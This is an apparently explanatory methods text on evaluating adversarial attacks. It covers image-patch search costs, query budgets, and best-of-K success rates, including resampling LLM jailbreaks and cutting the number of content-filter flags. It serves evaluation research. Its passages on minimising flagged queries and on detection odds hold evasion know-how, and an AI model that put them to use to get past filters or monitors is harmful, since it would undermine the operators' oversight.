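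One of the 100 pairs of unrelated classes had a patch that fooled half the class. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs combine only ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects. Resampling whole classes wouldn't fully solve this, since in Qiu's tests that method also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only ten templates.

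### Photographs unlike the dataset

These intervals apply only to photographs like the ones in the test. Suppose a patch flips half of the whale photographs taken from boats and a tenth of those taken from the air. If 40 of the 50 validation images were taken from boats, the measured success rate will be about 42%, with an interval of about 29% to 56%. But the success rate against a survey drone, which only takes photographs from the air, would be 10%. Adding more photographs in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 42%, not 10%.

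If the mix of photographs that the classifier will face is known, a tester can calculate a success rate for each kind and weight the rates by that mix. The mix can matter even within one dataset. Qiu tested programming systems on 40 tasks, choosing the software projects with equal probability. This made the average score 3 to 4 points too low, because the full benchmark has far more tasks from some projects than from others.

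Reweighting can't help with kinds of photograph that the dataset lacks. Casper and colleagues (2023) point out that test sets can miss failures caused by unfamiliar inputs and can reinforce the dataset's biases. For printed patches, lighting, camera and viewing angle add further variation. Pintor and colleagues designed their patches with such uncontrolled conditions in mind, but tested them by inserting them digitally into ImageNet photographs.

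Images can also stop being held out after years of reuse. Researchers have long compared classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images, and a person who designs patches may have seen many earlier results on them. Zhang and Zhao cite Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets to measure how much such reuse had inflated published accuracy. New photographs would be a good test of a patch too, especially if they were taken with the cameras and in the places where someone might use it.

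## How many candidates must be tried to find a working attack?

The class success rate measures how often an attack works once someone has found it, but not how many candidates they had to try first. A patch that changes a classifier's label on 60% of grey whale photographs is a much bigger problem if finding one like it takes two tries than if it takes ten thousand.

### Units of search cost

Researchers count candidates, queries, computing or working hours, and the same search can look cheap in one unit and expensive in another. For each pair of classes, SNAFUE, the automated search for natural pictures that work as patches, has these costs:

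| Unit | Cost for one pair of classes |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic patches trained | 30 |
| Training passes | 61,440 (64 batches of 32 images for each patch) |
| Natural pictures screened | 300 |
| Queries for the screening | 15,000 |
| Human time | none until someone interprets the results |

A training pass runs the classifier on an image and then works backwards to compute the gradient, which shows how to change the patch to make it stronger. Each pass takes roughly three times as much computing as a query, so training takes about twelve times as much as screening. Casper and colleagues describe training as the main bottleneck and screening as a marginal addition.

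The program also has to run 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier once, which averages about 53 pictures per pair over 5,000 pairs of classes. For someone interested in only one pair, running all the pictures would take more computation than any other step.

The expense and risk of a search also depend on whose model the attacker queries. Attackers who use their own copy pay for computing, but they can look inside the model and try as many candidates as they like without anyone noticing. On someone else's live system, each query may cost money, take time and leave a record. SNAFUE's 15,000 queries per pair all went to the researchers' own copy, and sending that many to a live system could be far more expensive.

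### The simple model

Suppose a share q of all candidates works, and the attacker tries them one by one until one does. If the results are independent, the chance that the first K candidates all fail is (1 − q)^K. The average number of tries is then 1/q, and a 95% chance of finding at least one working candidate takes

K = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

| Share that works, q | Average tries | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
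| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 6.9% | 14 | 10 | 42 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

When q is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/q tries, or three times the average.

Here q is the share of columns in the table of images and attacks that are good enough for the attacker's purpose, not the class success rate of any one attack. Of the natural pictures that SNAFUE kept for unrelated classes, 54% flipped at least one image and 0.1% flipped half the class. Under the simple model, an attacker needs about two tries on average to fool one image and about 1,000 to fool half the class.

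Small values of q are also hard to estimate. The 0.1% comes from one success in 1,000 patches, for which the Wilson interval is 0.02% to 0.56%. The average number of tries could therefore be from about 180 to 5,700, and the real uncertainty is larger because the patches were not independent. If a search finds no working attack, the same formula gives an upper limit on q of about 3/K. After 300 failures, as many as 1% of similar candidates might still work.

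### Where the simple model fails

The model doesn't fit SNAFUE's results for similar classes. If each of the ten patches per pair independently had a 6.9% chance of flipping at least half the class, 51% of the pairs (1 − 0.931¹⁰) would have at least one such patch. Only 963 of the 5,000 pairs did (19.3%, although the paper prints 19.5%).

The simple model, which gives an average of 14 tries, fails because the strong patches are clustered in the 963 successful pairs. These pairs had an average of 3.6 strong patches each. Someone who tried the ten patches for one of them in random order would need between 2.4 and 4.2 tries on average to find a strong one, depending on how evenly the strong patches are spread over these pairs. For the other 4,037 pairs, all ten tries would fail.

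When q, the chance that a candidate works, differs between pairs of classes, dividing 1 by the average q underestimates the average number of tries. If q is 20% for half of the pairs and 2% for the other half, the average q is 11%, which gives an estimate of about 9 tries. But the search takes 5 tries on average for the first half and 50 for the second, so the true average is 27.5. If q is 0 for some pairs, the search never ends for those pairs.

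Ten patches per pair are too few to show how q varies. At least two different assumptions fit SNAFUE's counts:

| Assumption about q | Pairs with a strong patch after 10 tries | After 100 tries | Chance that the next patch works after 10 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.9% for every pair | 51% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| 35% for about a fifth of the pairs, 0 for the rest | 19% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Varies smoothly between pairs (a beta distribution with an average of 6.9%) | 19% | 32% | 0.7% |

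Under both assumptions that fit, an attacker who can choose which pair of classes to attack has good reason to try another pair after ten failures. An attacker who needs one particular pair may search for a long time and find nothing. The 100-try figures are probably too high, because SNAFUE had already picked the ten most promising pictures and an eleventh would usually be weaker.

### The rejected candidates

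The figure of 14 tries also leaves out most of the work, since SNAFUE screened 300 pictures to get each set of ten. Over the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, it screened 1.5 million candidates and ended up with 3,451 strong patches. That is one in 435, or about 21,700 queries per strong patch. (Some of the rejected pictures may also have been strong, in which case the true cost of finding one is a little lower.)

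The strong patches are clustered in some pairs of classes, so finding a pair that has any takes more work. Only one pair in 5.2 had a strong patch, so an attacker who screened pairs one at a time would need about 78,000 queries on average to find such a pair. For unrelated classes, SNAFUE screened 30,000 candidates with 1.5 million queries and found one strong patch.

The program had picked the 300 pictures for their similarity to the synthetic patches, so they were not a random sample either. If picking them this way raised the success rate, the rate among randomly chosen natural pictures is even lower.

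A paper that reports only how many of its final candidates worked can greatly understate how many tries the search took. In this case, counting the screened pictures raises the average number of tries from 14 to 435.

### Ways of searching

A person who understands the model may need to try very few candidates. In 2021, Casper and colleagues tried ten or fewer natural patches for nearly every hand-designed attack they showed. But they chose which attacks to show, and the count leaves out the synthetic patches that gave them the ideas.

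Reading a map of the network's features takes human time instead. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that computing a map takes between several minutes and several hours, and that 100,000 recorded responses are often enough, though the baseball example used a million. The article does not state how long its authors spent comparing classes or how many comparisons gave them nothing to try, so we can't tell whether the baseball took little work to find.

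Goh and colleagues used two searches to find misleading words for CLIP. They found attacks with the targets "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" by examining units, and "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" by searching through ImageNet's class names.

At least 0.6% of the 1,000 names on the list worked, so trying names at random would take at most about 170 tries on average to find one that works. Testing every name on 1,000 images would take a million queries, which is feasible on one's own copy of the model. There is no such estimate for the other method because Goh and colleagues don't report how many units they examined.

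The success rates don't show that either method is better. Of the four attacks with published rates, looking through units produced the strongest ("trash") and the weakest ("$$$"), and searching the class names produced the second strongest ("shark"). But a search of class names can't find "$$$" or "meow", which aren't class names. Someone had to think of those, using the units as a guide.

Casper and colleagues varied the number of synthetic patches in SNAFUE from 4 to 64 on 100 pairs of classes and found little difference in how well the final natural patches worked. Training 4 synthetic patches instead of 30 would cut the computation in the most demanding step by 87%. They think the synthetic patches are largely redundant, which means the search may miss weaknesses that none of them exploits. Screening more natural pictures raised the scores, though perhaps partly by luck.

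If the attacker doesn't need a natural picture, gradient-based optimisation takes much less computation than screening, because it improves one candidate step by step instead of discarding each failure. For the unrelated classes, Casper and colleagues trained 3,000 synthetic patches and kept 1,000, which usually flipped more than half the class. If "usually" means more than half of the patches they kept, at least one in six of the trained patches was this strong. Producing one strong patch then takes at most about 12,000 training passes, compared with 1.5 million queries for the only strong natural patch. Even if a training pass takes three times as much computation as a query, the synthetic patch needs only about one-fortieth of the computation.

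For image-specific attacks, the gradient helps even more. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that a standard attack with full access to the model changed the predicted class of 99.9% of 10,000 ImageNet images, using 20 queries per image. Attacks without that access had a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

Comparing gradient-based attacks requires giving each the same budget. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks restart many times or tune their own settings, and that papers often don't count this extra work. The researchers gave 102 attacks the same budget, counting each run of the classifier and each gradient calculation.

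The software library an attacker uses can matter as much as the attack method. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks together. One method, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. A tester who used the second library might mistake its poor performance for evidence that working attacks on a model are rare.

### Searching on a live system

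An attacker without a copy of the model can still search for an attack by sending altered images to the system. How many images this takes depends on what the system returns. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) simulated three kinds of access to an ImageNet classifier. For each image, they picked a random target class and tried to make the classifier assign it by changing the image only faintly. They used 1,000 images for each of the first two kinds of access and 100 for the third.

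They give the price of one commercial image filter at the time as $2.40 per 1,000 queries. The last two columns apply that price, and a speed of one query per second, to their median counts:

| What the system returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Price | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 3 hours |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 14 hours |
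| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 31 days |

Hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries more than 200-fold but lowered the success rate by only 9 percentage points. From the success rates alone, hiding the probabilities would seem to give little protection.

These figures are for one image. The attacks are image-specific, so the attacker has to repeat the search for each new photograph, but needs to find a class-universal patch only once.

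Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a real service, Google Cloud Vision, and made it label a photograph of skiers as "dog". They allowed a change twice as large as in their other tests and don't report how many queries they used, so this single example doesn't show how much effort such an attack takes.

Later attacks use far fewer queries. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured several attacks that use only the model's top predicted class. The most efficient, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries. The drop from 2.7 million is partly because RayS had an easier task. It could produce any wrong label, whereas the 2018 attacks had to produce one particular class. The 328 queries also brought only about half of the images within the permitted size of change, while the older attack succeeded on 90%.

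### Success within a query budget

A query budget is the largest number of queries that an attack may use on one image. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query* (2020) explains the usual rule, which is that an attack counts as a failure if it hasn't succeeded by then. If T(x) is the number of queries that the attack needs on image x, the success rate within a budget B is

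S(B) = #(T(x) ≤ B) / n.

Plotting S(B) against B shows how much each additional query raises the success rate. Many papers instead report the final success rate and the average number of queries over the successful attacks. Because that average leaves out the failed attacks, it can make a better attack look worse.

Suppose attacks A and B are tested on the same 100 images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Both succeed on the same 50 easy images, using 100 queries per image. A fails on the 50 hard images, but B succeeds on those too, using 5,000 queries per image.

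| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success within 100 queries | 50% | 50% |
| Success within 10,000 queries | 50% | 100% |
| Average queries over successes | 100 | 2,550 |
| Average queries on images that both flip | 100 | 100 |
| All queries divided by successes | 10,100 | 2,550 |

B does at least as well as A on every image, but its average number of queries per successful attack is 25 times as high because A's average excludes the images on which A failed. Dividing all queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes gives a more sensible comparison.

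*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), reports the average number of queries over successful attacks only. On this measure, the new attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier one. This may understate the improvement, because the new attack also succeeded on more images, and the extra ones were probably harder.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* partly corrects for differences in which images each attack flips by comparing attacks on the same images. Its method needed 30% fewer queries on average than the Bandits attack when each average covered that attack's own successes, and 38% fewer on the images that a third, weaker attack also flipped.

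The best attack can also depend on the query budget, so the attack that does best at 200 queries may not be the best at 10,000. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) presents a method that outperformed competing attacks at up to 200 queries per image. One of those attacks, by Ilyas and colleagues, sends its queries in batches of 100, so it could take only two steps. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, attacks based on Bayesian optimisation are competitive only when the query budget is small.

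The number of queries also depends on whether the attacker needs to flip a particular image. In the example above, an attacker who will accept any flipped image can give up on each image after 100 queries and move on to the next, which takes 200 queries per success with either attack. An attacker who needs to flip one of the hard images has to use B and make 5,000 queries.

For a class-universal patch, the query budget covers the whole search rather than each image. The equivalent curve would plot the best patch's success rate on held-out images against the number of queries made so far. SNAFUE's test with different numbers of screened pictures comes close to this, but it apparently chose and scored patches on the same images.

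### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for harmful content, because a query that the system flags may get the attacker's account suspended, while an ordinary one costs almost nothing. They propose the formula

cost = (all queries × base price) + (flagged queries × extra price of a flag).

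They then measured both counts for existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating an answer as flagged if it was the class that the attacker wanted to avoid. These are some of the medians:

| Attack | Measure of size | All queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
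| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Boundary uses less than half as many queries as OPT but triggers only 23% fewer flags. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the 328 queries for RayS cost about 79 cents. If each flag cost the attacker an extra dollar, the total would be about $245. Because the price of a flag differs between systems and is hard to estimate, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers publish the number of both queries and flags so readers can apply their own prices.

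An attacker can have fewer queries flagged by making more unflagged ones, but sometimes needs vastly more. Debenedetti and colleagues produced a version of HopSkipJump that triggered 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flags under the ℓ2 norm but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. It therefore saves money only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. For RayS, triggering 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flags took only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries.

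*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends this approach to any ratio between the two costs and minimises the total cost instead of only the number of flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) questions whether such savings are enough in practice, because even a few hundred flagged queries would give defenders plenty of warning. If a system blocks the attacker after 20 flags, an attack that needs 100 flags and one that needs 1,000 both fail.

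Searching on a substitute model that the attacker controls avoids flags during the search, but the resulting attack may not work on the real target. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a commercial classifier that built its altered images without querying the classifier. Only 18% of the targeted attacks worked on it. By the 1/q rule, an attacker who had many such images and could use any of them would submit between five and six on average to get one that worked, while an attacker with a single image would fail 82% of the time.

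Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the reductions in queries reported for methods that use a substitute leave out the computation needed to train it, which is especially large for a classifier at ImageNet scale.

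## What does a success rate mean when the attacker can try again?

An attacker can use the same patch more than once. If the classifier still recognises the whale, the attacker may be able to take another photograph, or submit the same one again, and succeed the second time. A patch that works on one try in ten may be almost certain to work eventually, or it may never work on this whale, depending on why it fails.

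### The best-of-K rate

Let p be the single-try rate for one image, i.e. the probability that one try with the attack flips it. As with the candidates in a search, K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

This is the best-of-K rate. Unlike in a search, every try here uses the same attack on the same image.

If p is 10%, 20 tries succeed with a probability of 88%. It's tempting to put a whole class's average p into the formula, but that is only correct if every image has the same p. Here are three classes with an average of 10%:

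| Single-try rate of the images | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries | All of 5 tries succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for every image | 10% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% | 0.001% |
| 20% for half of them, 0 for the rest | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 100% for a tenth of them, 0 for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last class, the classifier always fails on a tenth of the images and never on the others, so trying again gains nothing.

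If tries are independent, putting the average p into the formula gives an upper limit on the class's best-of-K rate. Raising an image's p from 0 to 10% adds 88 points to its best-of-20 rate, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 11. A class in which some images have a high p and others have a p of zero therefore has a lower best-of-K rate than a class with the same average p spread evenly. As K grows, the rate approaches the share of images whose p is above zero.

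The last column is for an attacker who needs all K attempts to work. For one image, the probability of this is p^K. Averaged over images, it approaches the share of images that always flip as K grows. For a given average p, this attacker does best when p differs widely between images.

### 392 tries against one

Researchers have studied repeated tries most closely in language models, because the same request can get different answers. These models write by randomly picking one word or part of a word at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests. An attack, often called a jailbreak, succeeds on a request if the model complies.

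Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. But the experimenters had generated one answer per request with the older method and 392 with the new one, eight under each of 49 settings, and then used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392.

At a single-try rate of 1%, 392 tries succeed 98% of the time. If every request had the same single-try rate, the new method would need a rate of only 0.56% to reach 0.89. We can't convert the older method's 0.31 into a best-of-392 rate, which could be anything from 0.31, if the same requests always succeed, to nearly 1. So the two numbers don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to try 392 of the 500 versions of the attack that the older method goes through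 on the way to its final one.

They also reran the experiment with 100 requests and 49 answers per request under each setting. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At low temperatures there is little randomness, so a model gives nearly the same answer every time and p is close to 0 or 1, as in the last row of the table above. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others, so more requests had some chance of succeeding within 49 tries even though the average hardly changed.

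Chouldechova and colleagues examined another paper, which compared the best of about 50 tries for each of 17 attack methods with a baseline of one try per unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and most scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The two papers used different programs to judge success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attack that needs 50 tries to reach 60% may do no better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

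### Two conditions for a comparison

From cases like these, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful.

The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, a requirement they call conceptual coherence. They liken breaking it to running a medical trial that compares survival after two years under one treatment with survival after three years under another. Adding patients narrows the confidence intervals but doesn't make the comparison fairer.

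Each rate must also be valid, meaning that it accurately estimates the quantity it stands for. A rate can be invalid if some of the test requests don't clearly ask for something forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that one study had classed as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

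The other common source of error is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still differ by 14 points. We can work out the judge's two error rates from the figures they give:

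| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Repeated tries make false successes more common. If a judge wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a judge with f = 1% would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if every try had failed. After 392 tries it would report success on 98%, the same as if the attack really succeeded on 1% of single tries. A judge that seems accurate on single answers therefore needs another check on best-of-K results.

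Tests on image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because the classifier's label determines whether the attack worked. A wrong label in the dataset can produce a false success, but it affects every try on that image equally, so the error doesn't grow with K.

### Passing once and passing every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used the opposite requirement, counting an attack as successful only if the judge labeled the result harmful in all k checks. They tested four attack methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two language models as judges. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. One method's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the methods didn't change.

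With the judge's temperature at 1, one method's success rate over ten checks was 32% instead of 86%. When the researchers set the temperature to 0, the drop disappeared completely. The drop therefore came from judges giving different verdicts on repeated checks, and it is weak evidence of how reliably the attacks themselves work.

Requiring ten passes removes real successes as well as false ones. A judge that passes a real success 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is a simpler way to remove its randomness, although it may then repeat the same wrong verdict.

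The researchers also tried requiring ten passes during the search. Attacks found this way scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-check test than attacks that had needed only one pass. The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper mentions a set of ten test requests in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten, a single request changes the score for one run by 10 points.

### A ranking that changed with the number of tries

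Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small models with 50 requests. For two of the methods, called DeepInception and rewriting, they then changed the number of answers allowed per request on the model Vicuna-7B:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 32% (one answer) | 64% (up to 25 answers from five searches) |
| Revised test | 66% (five answers) | 16% (up to five answers from one search) |

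Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revised test took away four of rewriting's five starting points and most of its answers, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more. The methods also don't use equal amounts of computing at five answers per request, because rewriting uses the model to rephrase requests as well. Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole experiment once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

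DeepInception's results are a rough test of the best-of-K formula. If every request had a single-try success rate of 32%, at least one of five tries would succeed on 85% of them. The measured rate was 66%. With only 50 requests, chance could explain part of the gap, but we would also expect a gap if some requests are much harder than others.

In another test, they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without any attack, at the default temperature of the software they used. With one answer per request, none had succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 answers, the results were:

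| How success was decided | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The first rule counts even incoherent answers as successes, which explains some of the spread. But even 50% is a large increase from zero. If every request had the same p, a single-try success rate of 0.7% would be enough to reach 50% after 100 tries. At that rate, a test with one answer to each of the 50 requests has about a 70% chance of finding no successes. A score of zero on a single-try test is therefore weak evidence about the success rate after 100 tries.

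Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these rates say little about current language models. The arithmetic applies to any system whose answers vary.

### When another try on an image counts

Many image classifiers are deterministic, so they always give the same image file the same label. For a given file, p is either 0 or 1, and submitting the file again won't change the result.

Some defences deliberately add randomness. Randomised smoothing, for instance, adds different random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared this with a version that uses the same noise every time. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the classifier and worked out how often the vote would be wrong. Their attacker just resubmits the same image.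 The random version's accuracy kept falling with more tries, while the fixed version's stayed level. The fixed version did better at every vote size, even when the vote used 100 copies.

Fixing the noise can weaken a defence against other attackers. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it. Against an attacker who could calculate gradients, its accuracy was 88% with random noise but 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and rotating through three did as well as fully random noise. With three patterns, an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image more than three times.

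Another weakness of a deterministic classifier is that an attacker can submit images until it makes a mistake and then repeat that mistake indefinitely (*A Research Agenda*, 2019). The same image may not fool a randomised classifier the next time. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore treats success against such a classifier as a probability rather than a property of the image.

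Sending a system the same input several times is a useful check on whether it is deterministic. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial language models with the temperature at 0. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A camera filming a sticker produces many images a second, and each frame is a new try even against a deterministic classifier. These tries are far from independent. Shankar, Dave and colleagues collected 1,109 frames from one video collection for *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), and grouped each with about 20 neighbouring frames from within roughly a third of a second. Four people checked that the neighbours looked alike. With no attacker involved, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 67.5% of the original frames correctly, but it classified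 every frame correctly in only 52.5% of the groups. If the tries had been independent, each with a 67.5% chance of being right, it would have got all 20 right in fewer than one group in 1,000.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. Their "worst-of-k" attack tries k random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. This is a best-of-K attack, with the result reported as the classifier's remaining accuracy. Trying a full grid of 775 combinations on every image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 31%, so at least one combination fooled the classifier on about 59% of the images it had first recognised. Engstrom and colleagues report that a few random tries are usually enough.

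Changing a few pixels in an adversarial image also makes a new file, but the new image will usually succeed or fail as the old one did. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* therefore counts two successful images that differ in only a few pixels as one success.

Carter and colleagues placed a patch in the best of four corners. If they chose the corner separately for each image, their success rate is a best-of-4 rate. A patch with an independent 40% chance of working in each corner would flip 87% of images from at least one corner. The measured rate rose only from about 40% to about 50%, even though they also chose the patch's size. Either the patch tended to fail on the same images in every corner, or Carter and colleagues used one corner for all the images.

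More tries can also reverse the ranking of patches, as with the "plate" and "electric guitar" patches that Kimhi and colleagues tested at many positions.

### Plotting success against the number of tries

Because a ranking can depend on the number of tries, an experimenter should plot the best-of-K rate for every K up to the number of tries made, so that readers can look up the number that applies to their own case. This doesn't require a separate experiment for each K. If an image flipped in c of m random tries, its best-of-K rate is estimated by

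1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K tries out of m. An image that flipped in one of 20 tries, for example, has an estimated best-of-5 rate of 25%. The experimenter calculates this for each image and averages the results, which keeps the differences in p that an overall average would hide.

Extending the curve beyond m tries is risky. An image with a single-try rate of 3% has a 95% chance of flipping within 100 tries, but about an even chance of not flipping in the first 20. If it doesn't flip in those 20, it looks the same as an image that never flips. Monteuuis and colleagues adapt a method that assumes p follows a beta distribution and can predict the result of 1,000 tries from 100, but the accuracy of such predictions depends on how well that distribution describes the hardest cases.

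The plot also needs a baseline with the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified request once, and also as many times as the attack under the same settings. For a patch, the equivalent is to test the unpatched image and the control patch over as many frames, angles or positions as the attack patch.

In the video frames without a sticker, the classifier made at least one mistake in 47.5% of groups of 20 frames. Suppose a sticker raises that to 60%. The fair estimate of its effect is 12.5 points. Comparing the 60% with the 32.5% error rate on single frames without a sticker would overstate the effect as 27.5 points.

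*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models on the same 264 requests with and without attacks. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one. Both figures are shares of individual answers, so they compare single tries. An attacker who tried all 11 attacks in the analysis on each request would get an unsafe answer to a larger share of requests, and the fair baseline would then be 11 tries at each request without an attack.

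A paired baseline also limits the error that a poor judge can introduce. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, the measured difference between single-try rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true one. With a judge like the one in the two-model example, for which TPR − FPR is 0.6, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 6, but the judge's errors couldn't create a difference where none exists. The error rates may differ, however, because an attack can change the style of the answers as well as their content.

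## When do the success rate and the search cost make a practical threat?

A patch that took 20,000 queries to find and changes the classifier's label for 40% of whale photographs may be very useful to an attacker or not worth the trouble. It depends on how many times the attacker can use it and what happens when it fails.

### Spreading the cost of a search

An attacker pays for a class-universal patch once and can then paste it into any number of photographs. If the search costs C, the patch flips a share r of images, and the attacker uses it on N of them, the search cost per flipped image is

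C / (N × r).

With an image-specific attack, the attacker pays for a new search each time, so N drops out and the cost per flipped image stays the same. Suppose such an attack takes 1,000 queries per image and flips 90% of them:

| Photographs attacked | Patch (20,000 queries, flips 40%) | Image-specific attack (1,000 queries each, flips 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 queries per flipped image | 1,111 |
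| 10 | 5,000 | 1,111 |
| 45 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,111 |

The patch succeeds less than half as often, but it requires less searching in total for an attacker who has more than 45 photographs to get past the classifier. Anyone who receives a copy of the patch can use it without searching. An attacker who needs only one photograph to be misclassified gains nothing from being able to reuse the patch.

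A reused patch looks the same every time, so an operator who finds one copy can block the rest. If the operator has a 1% chance of finding and blocking the patch at each use, it lasts for 100 uses on average and takes 500 queries per flipped image. At 5%, it lasts for 20 uses and takes 2,500 queries per flipped image, so the image-specific attack again needs fewer queries. The patch may also stop working if the operator replaces the model.

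### The price of a failed try

Let r be the single-try rate, and let d be the probability that the defender catches the attacker after a failed try. The attacker keeps trying until one try succeeds or the defender catches them. The first try succeeds with probability r. For the second try to be the successful one, the first has to fail and go unnoticed, which gives (1 − r)(1 − d)r. Adding up all the tries gives

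r + (1 − r)(1 − d)r + (1 − r)²(1 − d)²r + ... = r / (r + (1 − r)d).

| Chance of detection after a failed try, d | Eventual success at r = 5% | Eventual success at r = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 50% | about 10% | 57% |
| 100% | 5% | 40% |

An attack that works on one try in 20 has an 84% chance of success against a defender who rarely notices failures, while an attack that works on two tries in five has only a 57% chance against a defender who notices half of them.

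The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of succeeding before the defender intervenes are r / ((1 − r)d), or the odds of success on a single try divided by d. Making detection ten times less likely helps the attacker as much as multiplying the single-try odds by ten.

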